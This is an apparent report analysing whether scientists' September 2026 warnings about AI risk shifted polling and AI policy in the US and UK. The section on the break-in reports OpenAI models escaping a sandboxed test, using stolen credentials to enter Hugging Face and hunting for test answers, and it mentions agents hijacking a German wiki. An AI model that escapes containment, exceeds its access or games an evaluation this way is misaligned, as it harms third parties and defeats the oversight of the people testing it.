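Most Americans told pollsters in September 2026 that they were worried about AI. It is harder to say whether the warnings that began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, made them more worried. Measuring a change requires asking similar samples the same question before and after the event, and most of the September polls used new questions.

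### What pollsters asked, and when

On some questions, opinion had hardly moved for years before the warnings. Every year since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the share who were more concerned at 52% in both 2023 and June 2026. The largest change in the series, a rise from 38% to 52%, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It has several possible causes, because ChatGPT became popular in that period and the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared.

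The overall share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI has stayed flat since 2023, but it rose from 42% to 55% among those under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

YouGov also found no change when it asked Americans, a year apart, which words described their feelings about advances in AI. Both times, 47% chose "concerned" (YouGov, 2025; YouGov, 2026).

On other questions, opinion was becoming more negative well before Coxon resigned. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, returning to roughly its 2023 level. Semafor was already covering those results in July. In Australia, the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) recorded a 12-point rise since 2024 in the share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits. A poll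 comparing autumn 2026 with 2025 might therefore have found a rise in negative views even if Coxon had not resigned.

After 8 September, pollsters asked about catastrophe more directly. Public First, polling for *Politico*, asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers how serious people thought the risks were. Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research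 organisation NORC.

In the table below, results share a row only if the same pollster repeated the question, so differences between rows are not evidence of a trend.

| Fieldwork or publication | Pollster and sample | Question | Result | Before or after 8 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 June 2023 | Rethink Priorities, 2,407 US adults | Agree with the extinction statement | 59% | Before |
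| July 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, 1,001 US voters (Kestin and Soares) | Agree with the extinction statement | 70% | Before |
| March 2025; 31 March–2 April 2026 | YouGov, 1,132 and 1,099 US adults | Feelings about "advances in artificial intelligence" | "Concerned": 47%; 47% | Before |
| Yearly; latest 22–28 June 2026 | Pew Research Center, 3,488 US adults in 2026 | Feelings about "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" | More concerned than excited: 52% (2023), 51%, 50%, 52% (2026) | Before |
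| Yearly; latest published by July 2026 | Gallup, US adults | Does AI do more harm than good? | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | Before |
| 2024; 2026 | Lowy Institute, Australians | Do "potential risks" outweigh "potential benefits"? | 52%; 64% | Before |
| A December before the warnings | YouGov, 1,287 UK adults | Concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity | 75% | Before |
| 2023; 2026 | YouGov, US adults | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | Liberals 42%; 61%. Conservatives 45%; 44% | Before; uncertain |
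| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First, 2,064 US adults (The Express Tribune) | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | At least moderate: 63% | After |
| Published 18 September 2026 | CBS News, US adults | Worried that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most | After |
| 18–21 September 2026 | YouGov, US adults | How serious are AI's risks? | "Very serious": Democrats 53%, Independents 45%, Republicans 29% | After |
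| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | After |
| Published 30 March and 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults | More harm than good in day-to-day life? | More harm: 53% in September, little changed | Before; after |
| Published 8 October 2026 | AP-NORC, US adults (Ortutay and Sanders) | Pace of AI development | "Too fast": 64% | After |

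Comparing results from different pollsters can give a misleading picture of how opinion about AI changed. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% of voters in a January Fox News poll thought AI was moving too fast. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, and AP-NORC found 64% in October. These differences more likely reflect the pollsters' different samples and ways of asking than a surge of alarm in spring and a fall after the warnings. Agreement with the extinction statement also seemed to jump by 11 points between June and July 2023, but one pollster surveyed adults and the other surveyed voters.

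Support for a pause also depends on which answers a poll offers. When Public First offered two options, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options in the same month, 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47% preferred to slow down. To find out whether support for a pause is growing, pollsters will have to repeat one of these questions.

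Quinnipiac's question about day-to-day harm is one of the few with both a recent baseline and a result from after the warnings, and the answers barely changed. The warnings could have had no effect. They were about losing control of AI, so they could also have made people more afraid of extinction without changing their view of chatbots at work or school. A March figure for the question about human survival would help show which explanation is right.

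Americans' fears also differ from those of the scientists who warned them. Even after weeks of news about rogue agents, 52% of people in a Quinnipiac poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing so on their own, while 33% were more concerned about the agents.

The most direct sign of a rise is YouGov's report in September that concern was growing in both the United States and Britain. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as the first warnings. General concern in Britain had little room to grow, since only 20% had told YouGov in December that they were not worried about AI threatening humanity. If YouGov repeated that question, a rise would be easier to detect in the share who were "very concerned", which was 29%. But on 10 September it asked Britons a different question, whether AI "ending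 all human life" was a realistic prospect.

Small effects are also easy to miss. Suppose that 40% of adults heard the warnings and one in ten of them changed their answer to a poll question. The national figure would move by 4 points. But if a pollster interviews 1,000 people before the event and 1,000 after it, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 4.4 points.

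A warning could therefore change the minds of millions of people and leave no clear trace in an ordinary poll.

### An hour of direct persuasion

The effect of a warning is easier to see when researchers survey the same people before and after they hear it, as Kestin and Soares did at a Harvard talk on extinction risk. Soares spoke to about 180 people for 13 minutes, Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience then asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%.

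The median makes the change look larger than it was. Because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, the median could move only by whole ranges. The average rose by only about 6 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimates, and 6 lowered them.

The 15 newcomers, who had heard little about the argument, raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Most of the public is probably more like the newcomers. But the newcomers chose to spend an evening on the subject, while most people who came across the September warnings saw a headline or a short post.

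Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with the extinction statement, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left because the argument did not convince them, the results overstate its effect. The study also had no comparison group. It is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can change the views of willing listeners, but a poor guide to how much a week of news can change a country's opinion.

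### The break-in, jobs and politics

Even if concern clearly rose between June and late September, the rise could have several causes. The strongest alternative to the warnings is the July break-in at Hugging Face. Nolan describes how two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system, escaped from an isolated test environment. They found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and look for the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own testing.

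The break-in returned to the news while pollsters were measuring the effect of the warnings. On 16 September The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the attack. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which could refer to the break-in as well as Coxon's resignation.

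It may not make sense to divide the credit between the break-in and the warnings. The break-in alarmed people inside the AI companies, and Bengio cited it in his September warning, but most people in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of it. If they learned about it in September because scientists and journalists kept bringing it up, then the warnings drew public attention to the evidence the break-in provided.

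Worry about jobs was growing too. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. In Pew's June survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 64% in 2024. The increase was largest among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, and their general concern about AI has also grown the most. Worry about job prospects is a more natural explanation for that pattern than fear of extinction, because extinction would threaten every age group.

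The warnings also set off a political argument. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development in September, while President Trump dismissed the danger and said a slowdown would help China. A voter who became more worried that month could have been influenced by a scientist, a chief executive or dislike of the president.

### How researchers could separate the causes

The best evidence would come from a large survey that was already under way on 8 September. Interviewers reach some people a few days before others, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, so people who answered on 6 and 7 September could be compared with those who answered on 9 and 10 September. Both groups had lived through the break-in, the same job market and the same election campaign. A large difference in opinion about AI between them would be good evidence that the first warnings had an effect, though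 that effect might fade within a week.

A survey question asked every week from June to October would show whether concern rose in late July, in September or steadily throughout. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes fairly close to this design. Its researchers put the same core questions to about 1,300 Americans in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. A third round in the autumn would measure the combined effect of everything since mid-July. They would also need a round from August to separate the effect of the break-in from that of the warnings.

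Researchers could also interview the same people several times and ask which events they had heard about. This would be less conclusive, because people who already worry about AI probably follow news about it more closely. Another clue is where concern grew most. Growth mainly among workers whom AI could replace would suggest that job fears were responsible, while growth mainly on questions about extinction and loss of control would suggest that the warnings were.

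The warnings probably raised public concern about AI somewhat. Experiments have found that even a few headlines about catastrophe can do this, and YouGov reported increases in concern around the time of the warnings. The size and duration of the effect are unknown.

### Is AI risk becoming a partisan issue?

Democrats are more worried than Republicans in every recent poll that allows a comparison, but the size of the gap depends on the question. YouGov's March question was about technology in general, not only AI.

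| Date in 2026 | Answer | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| May | AI is developing too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| 13–15 September | AI development should pause | 58% | 44% | 14 |
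| 18–21 September | AI's risks are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The questions differed between dates, so the near tripling of the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the last column over six months may not reflect a change in opinion. The gap is largest for the most strongly worded answer. Republicans may be about as likely as Democrats to see some danger but much less likely to call it very serious, and that could have been equally true in March.

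The question that YouGov repeated provides better evidence. In 2023, conservatives were 3 points more likely than liberals to be concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, liberals were 17 points more likely, a shift of 20 points. If YouGov interviewed about 300 liberals and 300 conservatives each time, chance could account for a shift of about 11 points. The divide is therefore probably real, but it developed at some point over three years. It is unclear whether the latest interviews took place before or after 8 September.

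Not every study finds a political divide. Before the September warnings, Clearer Thinking, a group that runs online psychology studies, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. It asked about 16 different worries, so the overall figure could have hidden a split over extinction.

Conservatives' concern barely changed, which suggests that Trump did not talk them out of their fears. His dismissals may have kept their concern from rising, because voters often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they support. Liberals may also have become more worried because they associate AI companies with his administration.

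The parties have not yet split into one for AI safety and one against it. Most Trump voters still see at least a moderate risk, and few Americans think one party would handle AI better than the other, as Ortutay and Sanders report. AI scientists who want support from both sides can still appeal to voters on the right, though those voters are less worried than voters on the left.

### Do people believe the people who warned them?

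The September and October polls focused more on companies than on scientists. Quinnipiac measured trust in company leaders, and *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons were not fans of the large AI companies. These results don't show how much people trust AI scientists, whom they may judge quite differently.

Public First asked Americans about the motives of AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity. About half thought the leaders really believed it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Only a minority therefore saw the warnings as hype, even though most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. But "AI leaders" could mean company executives such as Amodei or scientists such as Hinton. A clearer test would repeat the ratings of AI scientists that Walter and colleagues collected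 in February 2025, asking separately about those who work for AI companies and those who don't.

### Belief without priority

Fear of extinction seems to have surprisingly little to do with whether voters treat AI as a priority. In The Argument's poll of May and June 2026, 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues, but only about 2% did both:

- Among voters who thought extinction likely, 2 / 27 ≈ 7% put AI in their top two.
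- Among all other voters, 4 / 73 ≈ 5% did.

The published figures are rounded, so these two shares are too close to tell apart. Persuading more people that AI could kill them might therefore do almost nothing to make it a higher priority for them.

Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for The Argument, think the danger stays theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already common. Jain compared this to abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 gave little hint of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. Yank-Jacobs feared that AI would become a priority only after a crisis.

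Later polls show no sign that the September warnings made AI a top concern for voters. In early October, the share of Americans naming inflation as their most important issue reached a new high, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that voters' top priorities at the end of the month were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. AP-NORC also found that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

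These rankings could still hide a real change. If the share of voters who put AI in their top two issues had doubled from 6% to 12%, AI would still have ranked far behind inflation. Respondents can also choose only a limited number of top issues, so AI can matter more to them and still fall in the rankings when prices rise or a war begins.

AI became an election issue in some places, mainly because of the data centres that run it. Data centres featured in several major races, and EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72% of people opposed an AI data centre in their community. In another poll, described by RealClearPolling in February, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. A politician can satisfy these voters by blocking a data centre or capping electricity bills, without addressing the dangers that Hinton and Christiano describe.

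## Did the warnings change AI policy?

Governments have taken many steps on AI since 2023, nearly all of them after some well-known researcher had warned about it. That order of events proves little, because researchers have warned so often that almost any measure would follow a warning. A claim of influence is more convincing if it meets four conditions:

1. The warning came before officials started work on the measure.
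2. Officials cited the warning or met its authors.
3. The measure matches what the authors asked for.
4. No other cause explains the measure as well.

Citations are unreliable evidence of whether a warning changed policy, because politicians quote scientists to justify what they already planned and can also act on a warning without mentioning it. Ruling out other causes is the hardest condition to meet in showing that a warning had an effect, and the most informative.

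How far a measure got also matters. A hearing shows that officials are paying attention, a bill is only a proposal, and an adopted rule does little if nobody enforces it. The table leaves out timing because all the measures in it came after the 2023 warnings.

| Measure | Officials cited or met the authors | Matches the request | No equally good rival cause | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
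| UK summit and safety institute, 2023 | Yes | Partly | Partly | New institute, voluntary promises |
| US executive order, 2023 | Partly | Partly | No | Adopted, then repealed |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legislature passed it, governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Adopted |
| US order and export controls, June 2026 | Unclear | Partly | No | Adopted, enforced case by case |
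| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Proposed |
| Trump's task force, October 2026 | Partly | No | No | Announced |
| UK call for human control, November 2026 | Unclear | Partly | No | Proposed |

### The 2023 summit and executive order

Rishi Sunak announced on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. On 26 October he quoted the statement in a speech about AI's dangers. At Bletchley Park the following week, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do the testing.

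The signatories had asked for extinction risk to become a global priority, and an international summit is a reasonable start. Their statement probably affected the summit's agenda more than the decision to hold it. The government had already promised £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, ChatGPT had drawn ministers' attention to AI, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead the field. Without the statement, though, ministers might have spent the two days discussing jobs or bias.

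The pause letter was less successful, since no government imposed a moratorium. The summit's promises were voluntary. In February 2025 a new British government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus to crime and national security.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit. It required companies to notify the government when they trained models using more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold no publicly known model had then reached, and to share the results of safety tests. Many of the scientists wanted such tests, but the order also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, which were closer to the concerns of critics such as Timnit Gebru. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain had also added to the president's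 worries.

Donald Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the administration's argument that excessive rules would slow innovation. Hinton had raised his public estimate of extinction risk weeks earlier. The election mattered more to the order's fate than Hinton's stronger warning, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature.

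Members of Congress proposed 181 AI bills in 2023, up from 88 the year before, but they passed no comprehensive AI law. The bill counts are cited in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists Bengio as a speaker on AI risk, alongside Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that has fought strict AI rules. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, and 14 became law, mostly on narrow subjects such as faked videos in political advertising.

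### What local officials thought

Direct evidence on policymakers' own opinions is rare. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected county, town and township officials in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. The table shows the share who agreed that the government should regulate AI.

| Officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

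With samples this size, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 6 points, so the 18-point rise is almost certainly real. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

The timing fits the warnings and ChatGPT's release equally well. The second survey began after the pause letter and was under way when the extinction statement appeared, but Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts credit ChatGPT's release with the wider surge in regulation. The researchers did not ask officials whether they had heard any scientist's warning. Comparing responses from just before and just after 30 May, when the extinction statement appeared, would help isolate its effect, if enough officials responded in those weeks.

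Support for particular policies did not change significantly. This could mean that officials wanted regulation more without having decided what it should do. But each official saw only five of the fifteen policy questions, so the survey could easily have missed a shift of less than about 10 points.

These officials also had little say over advanced AI. More than half thought they were unlikely to make any decision about AI in the next few years, and 52% did not feel informed enough to make one. Their answers are better evidence that the political mood changed than that the warnings influenced any rule.

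### California's two bills

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of scientists' warnings turning into a detailed proposal. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a company whose carelessness led to a disaster.

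Hinton and Bengio backed the bill in a letter that called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House. Anthropic cautiously supported it after amendments. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

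Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used for anything risky, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. The objection has merit, but it also suited wealthy companies that employ many people in California. It isn't possible to tell from the veto message whether the bill's flaws or the companies' interests mattered more.

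Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. Wiener had dropped the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill.

The protection for employees closely matches what staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic requested in their 2024 letter. The rest of the law is much weaker than what Hinton and Bengio had supported. It drew on advice from an expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto. Scientists' warnings seem to have helped put catastrophic risk before the legislature, while companies' opposition helped decide how much of the first bill survived.

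### The 2025 calls for limits

The two international appeals of autumn 2025 led to no binding limits. Two days after the release of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A year later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

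The call to prohibit superintelligence found supporters in American politics. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, signed it and appeared at a Washington AI conference in September 2026 that also featured Senator Bernie Sanders. Such a broad alliance is unusual, but neither man could secure a majority in Congress.

### Security fears in June 2026

The strongest federal action on AI in 2026 came three months before Jacob Coxon resigned. On 2 June, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre links this change of course to AI systems that could attack thousands of computer networks at once. The Brennan Center (2026) also describes the order as an attempt to oversee cybersecurity risks.

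The order did not set up compulsory licensing, and Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have done so without authority from an existing or new law. Nolan reports that on 12 June officials used export-control law to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that the company complied by suspending Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks. Two weeks after the ban, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not want this process to become the long-term default.

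Despite their different politics, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both argue that the supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory in practice. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot easily tell what a company must do to pass.

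Reviewing powerful models before release is close to what Hinton and many other scientists want, but they want independent evaluators and clear rules. The June measures relied instead on private decisions by officials worried about hacking. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also includes another explanation, that the administration was punishing Anthropic after a long feud over military uses of Claude, but that would not explain the limits on OpenAI. Security fears explain both actions better than either the feud or warnings about extinction.

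### Congress after the September warnings

Within three days of Coxon's resignation on 8 September, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had responded with calls for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Representative Don Beyer hoped that "warnings like these" would persuade his colleagues to act. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reports that even Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stresses the race with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

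A senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI. One anonymous remark is thin evidence, but it shows that a politician can doubt the person giving a warning and still want Congress to look into AI.

The main bills under discussion all had earlier origins:

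- Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted large developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk. Their bill would also block state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft in June.
- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had already proposed that powerful models must have a "kill switch".
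- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had a bill for the Energy Department to test advanced AI, including for loss of control.
- John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was working with Amy Klobuchar and Cruz on a bill that built on one from the previous Congress.
- Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their plan to ban superintelligence the week before Coxon resigned, as Common Dreams reports.

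The September warnings therefore drew more attention to proposals that already existed. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal used the moment to press for a vote. Earlier warnings may still have shaped the bills, several of which address dangers that scientists had described for years.

Hinton made his case to senators in person on 16 September, at a private briefing where Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra also spoke. Tegmark is a physicist who co-founded FLI, and Cotra is an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* points out that the organisers scheduled no speakers from the big AI companies, whereas the Senate's 2023 forums had included many executives.

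Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported that Sanders announced the briefing the day after Coxon resigned. Sanders wanted the experts to discuss both the break-in and the wider danger, so the briefing is evidence that an incident and a warning can work together. Tegmark told Fox that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously and that he wanted an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines (Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). However, Sanders did not need persuading, and Tegmark is not a neutral judge of his own success.

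A week later, Sanders and Casar published their bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

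This bill matches a warning more closely than any other federal proposal does. It goes further than the 2025 superintelligence statement, whose signatories left room to lift the ban. Sanders also cited the people building AI as a reason to act, and some of them, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill. But he had other reasons to confront the AI companies, such as his long-standing opposition to concentrated wealth.

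The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to modify their own functions or deceive people. Depending on how officials defined those abilities, the ban might cover systems already in use. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted something "more measured".

Public opinion was not the main obstacle to the plan. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found that 68% of likely voters supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The firm published the poll the day after Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have had much effect on the answers. Republican leaders, however, wanted a different policy.

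House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to pass. The House also planned to meet for only four more days before the November elections, which left little time to pass one.

The companies and their critics also disagreed about the remedy. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill within a week. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to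 Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks made lawmakers more alarmed but did not unite them behind any of these bills. A more specific request might have helped, but it would also have given opponents something definite to attack, as SB 1047 did.

### Trump, Amodei and Burnham

On 14 September, Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Two weeks later he met AI executives at the White House, and Johnson left promising "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).

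In November Trump softened his language further, telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on the 19th he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

The warnings probably contributed to this change of tone, because they made the subject hard for any president to avoid. Trump also faced an election, a series of break-ins by AI agents, and public calls for a slowdown from some of the richest people in the industry. The executives at the White House included Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, and Jensen Huang, who plays down the danger. The scientists had not asked for a task force led by an intelligence chief, and announcing one does not oblige companies to act.

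Dario Amodei made a much more detailed request in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposed a general pause but wanted laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the leading labs. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei's plan resembles Hinton's call for independent evaluators and addresses the fear of runaway self-improvement in the July employees' letter, which he had signed. But it comes from a company that the law would bind, and David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). If Congress adopts parts of it, historians will struggle to separate the influence of Anthropic's researchers from that of its lobbyists.

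Other executives have changed position too. According to *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* on the blog thezvi, Sam Altman told senators in May 2025 that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". By September 2026, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules. The Next Web reports that the proposed rules were based on requirements OpenAI said it already met, and that a political group funded by OpenAI's president was spending money to oppose state regulation. OpenAI's leaders may have become more worried, or they may have preferred one mild national law to many stricter state ones.

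British Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged countries on 30 November 2026 to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight and the disclosure of risks (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The red-lines appeal had called for an international agreement by the end of 2026, and Burnham's proposal to start negotiating one came a month before that deadline.

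Burnham's language closely follows the researchers' warnings, but the year's incidents could have prompted the same speech. He also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. Seeking international agreement first makes sense for a technology that crosses borders, but also lets a government postpone rules at home.

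### Two readings of the record

One reading is that the warnings made rules possible by introducing officials to the idea of losing control of AI. Few legislators discussed that risk in 2022, but four years later bills in Congress mentioned it by name. The warnings also affected how officials understood later events. After the Hugging Face break-in, some senators invited Hinton to explain what it might mean for humanity, rather than treating it as an ordinary hacking case.

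The other reading is that policy changed mainly because of incidents, security concerns and company interests. Scientists issued warnings throughout 2025, yet the federal government removed requirements that year and added no similar ones. It changed course in 2026, when models became good enough at hacking to alarm security officials. Companies also influenced which proposals became law, since California enacted the bill that Anthropic endorsed rather than the stronger one that most large developers had opposed.

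Europe's experience also fits the second reading better. Europe had a binding law partly because officials started work on it before the famous warnings began. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT or the extinction statement, although legislators later added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. The act now requires companies to report serious incidents, and OpenAI used that procedure after its agents hijacked a German wiki.

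The first reading explains speeches, hearings and bills fairly well, and the second explains most of the rules that companies had to obey. The main exception is California, where people who had organised a warning helped write a bill, and a weaker version became law.

Internal documents would be better evidence than dates and quotations. The scientists had more influence than the final text of the June 2026 order suggests if early drafts covered loss of control and later ones covered only hacking, and less if no draft mentioned loss of control.

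The new Congress will provide another case. Londono (2026) says in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that its members have shown an appetite for strict AI rules, but Trump would likely veto a bill imposing them. Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, hopes this will lead to a light-touch compromise. Supporters of anything stronger would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and therefore many Republican votes.

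## Do individual warnings or joint scientific assessments do more to produce rules?

In 1987 governments agreed on a treaty to protect the ozone layer, thirteen years after two chemists warned that common industrial gases were destroying it. The astronomer Carl Sagan's 1983 warning about nuclear winter reached millions of magazine readers in a single day, but no rule followed. Publicity alone therefore doesn't explain which warnings lead to rules. Assessment bodies, panels of scientists that review evidence for governments under agreed procedures, may explain more. Two now cover AI, and Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both.

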